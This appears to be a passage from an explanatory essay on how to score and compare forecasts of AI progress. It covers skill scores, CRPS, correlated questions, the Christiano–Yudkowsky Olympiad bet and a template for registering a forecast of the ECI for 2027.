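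The log score can also give one question too much influence. A forecaster who says 0.1% for something that happens gets a penalty of 6.9, about as much as the total for 65 correct forecasts made with 90% confidence. That penalty is reasonable if the forecaster really was that overconfident, but a typing error or a badly worded question would lead to the same penalty.

### Skill scores

A low penalty may just mean that the questions were easy. A skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a reference, such as a no-change or trend forecast:

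skill score = 1 − (forecaster's average penalty / reference's average penalty)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score.

A skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast. Cotra's forecast of 169 for the ECI at the end of 2026 was about 5 points below the latest record, while a no-change forecast was 20 points below it. Based on the size of these errors, her skill score relative to the no-change forecast is 0.75. The trend forecast was also about 169, so her skill score relative to it is zero.

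It is usually fairest to score forecasters against the best forecast that anyone could have copied. *The copier line* does this for ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, by comparing 527 entries with the market price the forecasters were shown. It finds that 437 were significantly less accurate than the price. Anyone forecasting the ECI for 2027 can look up Epoch's trend first, so beating a no-change forecast shows very little skill.

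Skill can also depend on how far ahead people forecast. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) tested forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths and found that no team beat a simple statistical benchmark when forecasting one week ahead. Some teams beat it at three and four weeks, especially in the first wave. A good record of forecasting AI benchmark results a month ahead is therefore weak evidence about someone's forecasts for the next year.

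For a number such as the ECI, the reference can be a full range of outcomes. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for whether the index will be at most 170, at most 171 and so on, across every possible threshold. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the size of the error. The table assumes a bell curve centred on 169 and an outcome of 174.

| Standard error of the forecast | CRPS |
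|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 5.0 |
| 2 points | 3.9 |
| 5 points | 3.0 |
| 10 points | 3.3 |
| 20 points | 5.2 |

A forecaster who misses by 5 points scores best with a stated standard error of about 5 points. Claiming too much precision or giving a range too wide to be useful lowers the score.

### Saying no to everything

Suppose a survey asks about 100 dramatic events and five of them happen. A forecaster who gives every event 0% is right 95% of the time and has an average Brier score of 0.05, which looks excellent. Another forecaster gives 50% to ten events, including the five that happen, and 1% to the rest. Her Brier score of 0.025 is also small, but only she gave any warning, and her skill score relative to the first forecaster is 0.5.

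Counting right and wrong answers hides even more. Forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% both count as "no", so they get the same mark whatever happens. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this method only checks which side of 50% a forecast is on, and that the threshold can instead be set by the costs of a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%, so a company would buy it if it trusted the 8.6% forecast but not if it trusted the 2.3% forecast. An average score over many questions can hide a mistake like this if the cautious forecaster gains a little on each event that doesn't happen.

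### Judging only the dramatic outcomes

Judging forecasters only on the events that did happen would be just as unfair. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show why with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One forecaster uses the available information as well as possible, while an "extremist" takes the same forecast and always adds 2.5.

| | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
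|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecast | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is about four times worse overall but looks better in the extreme cases alone. Lerch and colleagues mention the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that people who expect to be judged only after an extreme event have a reason to exaggerate its probability, since nobody will check their false alarms.

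A fair test groups forecasts by their stated probability and checks how often the events in each group happened. For example, about a tenth of the AI events given a probability of about 10% should have happened. A list of AI milestones that surprised forecasters can't show whether they were well calibrated, because even well-calibrated forecasters will have given low probabilities to many of the events on it.

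Forecasters can also choose which questions to answer. *Scoring Rules and Automated Market Makers* notes that average Brier scores are hard to compare if one person answered easier questions. Comparing two forecasters only on questions both answered removes most of this problem, but it doesn't help if the questions are unrepresentative, for instance because the organisers picked the most exciting possibilities.

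### Few questions and shared causes

Even on a fair set of questions, the worse forecaster can win by luck. Suppose the 8.6% forecast is the true probability for each of 38 independent questions, the number resolved so far from the 2022 tournament. A forecaster who says 2.3% would get the better Brier score about 35% of the time. With 200 questions, that chance falls to about 4%.

On more varied questions, small differences in skill are harder to detect. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, uses 1,417 questions to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, which is also the expected difference between our two forecasts if 8.6% is right. Early results can also be misleading. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, but three had dropped below it by April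 as more questions resolved. This account comes from *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) by Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasters doing well.

AI questions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one strong model can settle many of them at once. If n questions all have the same correlation r with one another, they are worth roughly this many independent questions:

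effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 benchmark questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.9.

Adding up log scores is especially misleading when the outcomes are correlated. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the total measures the probability a forecaster gave to the whole set of outcomes only if the events are independent. Going by the totals for the four AI questions from 2022, the experts gave the results 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Because those outcomes were related, the evidence in the experts' favor is closer to what a single question would provide, about 3 to 1.

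Contests that reward only the winner make this worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a question set in which the 2024 US presidential election affected many answers. A forecaster who bets confidently on one result throughout has a better chance of coming first than one who states honest probabilities. Someone in an AI contest could do the same by assuming 2027 will bring a huge leap and answering every question accordingly. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods.

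Separate periods would also help explain why forecasters have underestimated AI so often. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts regard the errors from 2022 to 2026 as one big correlated failure, after which accuracy should return to normal. Others suspect that starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI, even though it works well elsewhere. The existing scores can't settle this because they contain hundreds of forecasts but cover only a few years, and a result from 2027 would add only one more year, however many questions it covered.

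### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, discussed whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano first put the chance at 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%". Christiano set out the terms of their bet in a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and later treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

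Christiano also worked out how much credit each of them could earn. He measured it in bits, which are log scores with base 2 instead of the natural logarithm:

credit to Yudkowsky if AI wins gold = log₂(16% / 8%) = 1 bit

credit to Christiano if it doesn't = log₂(92% / 84%) = 0.13 bits

AI reached gold in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result. One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, raising Yudkowsky's weight from 50% to 67%. Even that is probably too much, since Christiano said that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully and that he had never worked in the field. A commenter argued for increasing Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%.

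Both men had also thought gold unlikely. If the true chance was 16%, one such bet would provide only 0.05 bits of evidence for Yudkowsky on average, because most of the time AI would fail and Christiano would gain a little. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour would take almost 90 independent bets like it. With a bolder forecast of 33%, he would have gained more from a gold medal (2 bits), but he would have lost almost half a bit without one.

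Christiano learned much more from the outcome about AI than about who was the better forecaster. He had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He didn't think it would be much evidence about whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, since Olympiad results showed almost no trend. Their deeper disagreement was about how suddenly AI would transform the world, and they had struggled to find any question about the near future that they would answer differently because of it.

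They at least agreed on how to judge the result. Before the 2025 contest, someone who appears to be Christiano wrote on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of the Manifold market, that he would accept a credible public announcement. The AI had to exist before 15 July and solve enough of that year's problems fully correctly to earn gold.

### Registering a one-year forecast

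*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unambiguous and timely resolution among the main qualities of a good question. A forecaster can test a question's wording by asking two people to resolve it for the year just ended, then rewriting it if they disagree.

The table shows how someone might register a forecast of the ECI for 2027. The probabilities are only illustrative.

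| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Highest ECI score of any publicly available model, minus the score of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Date of forecast and deadline | 4 December 2026; 31 December 2027 |
| Source | Epoch AI's published table on 31 January 2028, with both scores from the same edition |
| Median | 15 points |
| 80% interval | 8 to 25 points |
| Threshold probabilities | 5% for less than 5 points; 5% for more than 30 points |
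| Reference forecasts | 0 points (no change); 15 points (trend) |
| Scores | Size of error for the median; interval penalty; Brier and log scores for the thresholds |

Forecasting the gain over a named model avoids problems when Epoch recalculates its scale. The threshold probabilities must also be consistent with the interval. A forecaster who sets the top of an 80% interval at 25 points has given a 10% chance to any larger gain, so they can't give a 15% chance to a gain of more than 30.

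A simple proper penalty for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. If the index rises by 28 points, the interval in the table gets a penalty of 17 + 10 × 3 = 47. A narrower interval of 12 to 18 points would get 6 + 10 × 10 = 106.

A forecast's score can depend on when someone checks the source. For example, a later correction to the OSWorld result in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* doubled the median forecast's error. The registration should include a rule on whether corrections count and for how long.

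Fair scoring also needs a rule for when a measure stops working. If METR reports only that a time horizon is "at least 16 hours", a question about exceeding 10 hours can resolve as yes, but one about exceeding 40 hours can't be resolved and shouldn't count as a no. If METR withdraws the measure, the forecaster can use a replacement named in advance, as long as someone has scored the same older models on both measures.

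Cancelling a question should be the last resort, because tests often become useless when AI improves faster than their designers expected. Cancelling every such question would remove many of the bold forecasters' successes and make the cautious forecasters look better than they were. If scores reach a test's ceiling, questions about thresholds below it should still count, and the registration should define the final value as "at least" the highest score the test can measure.
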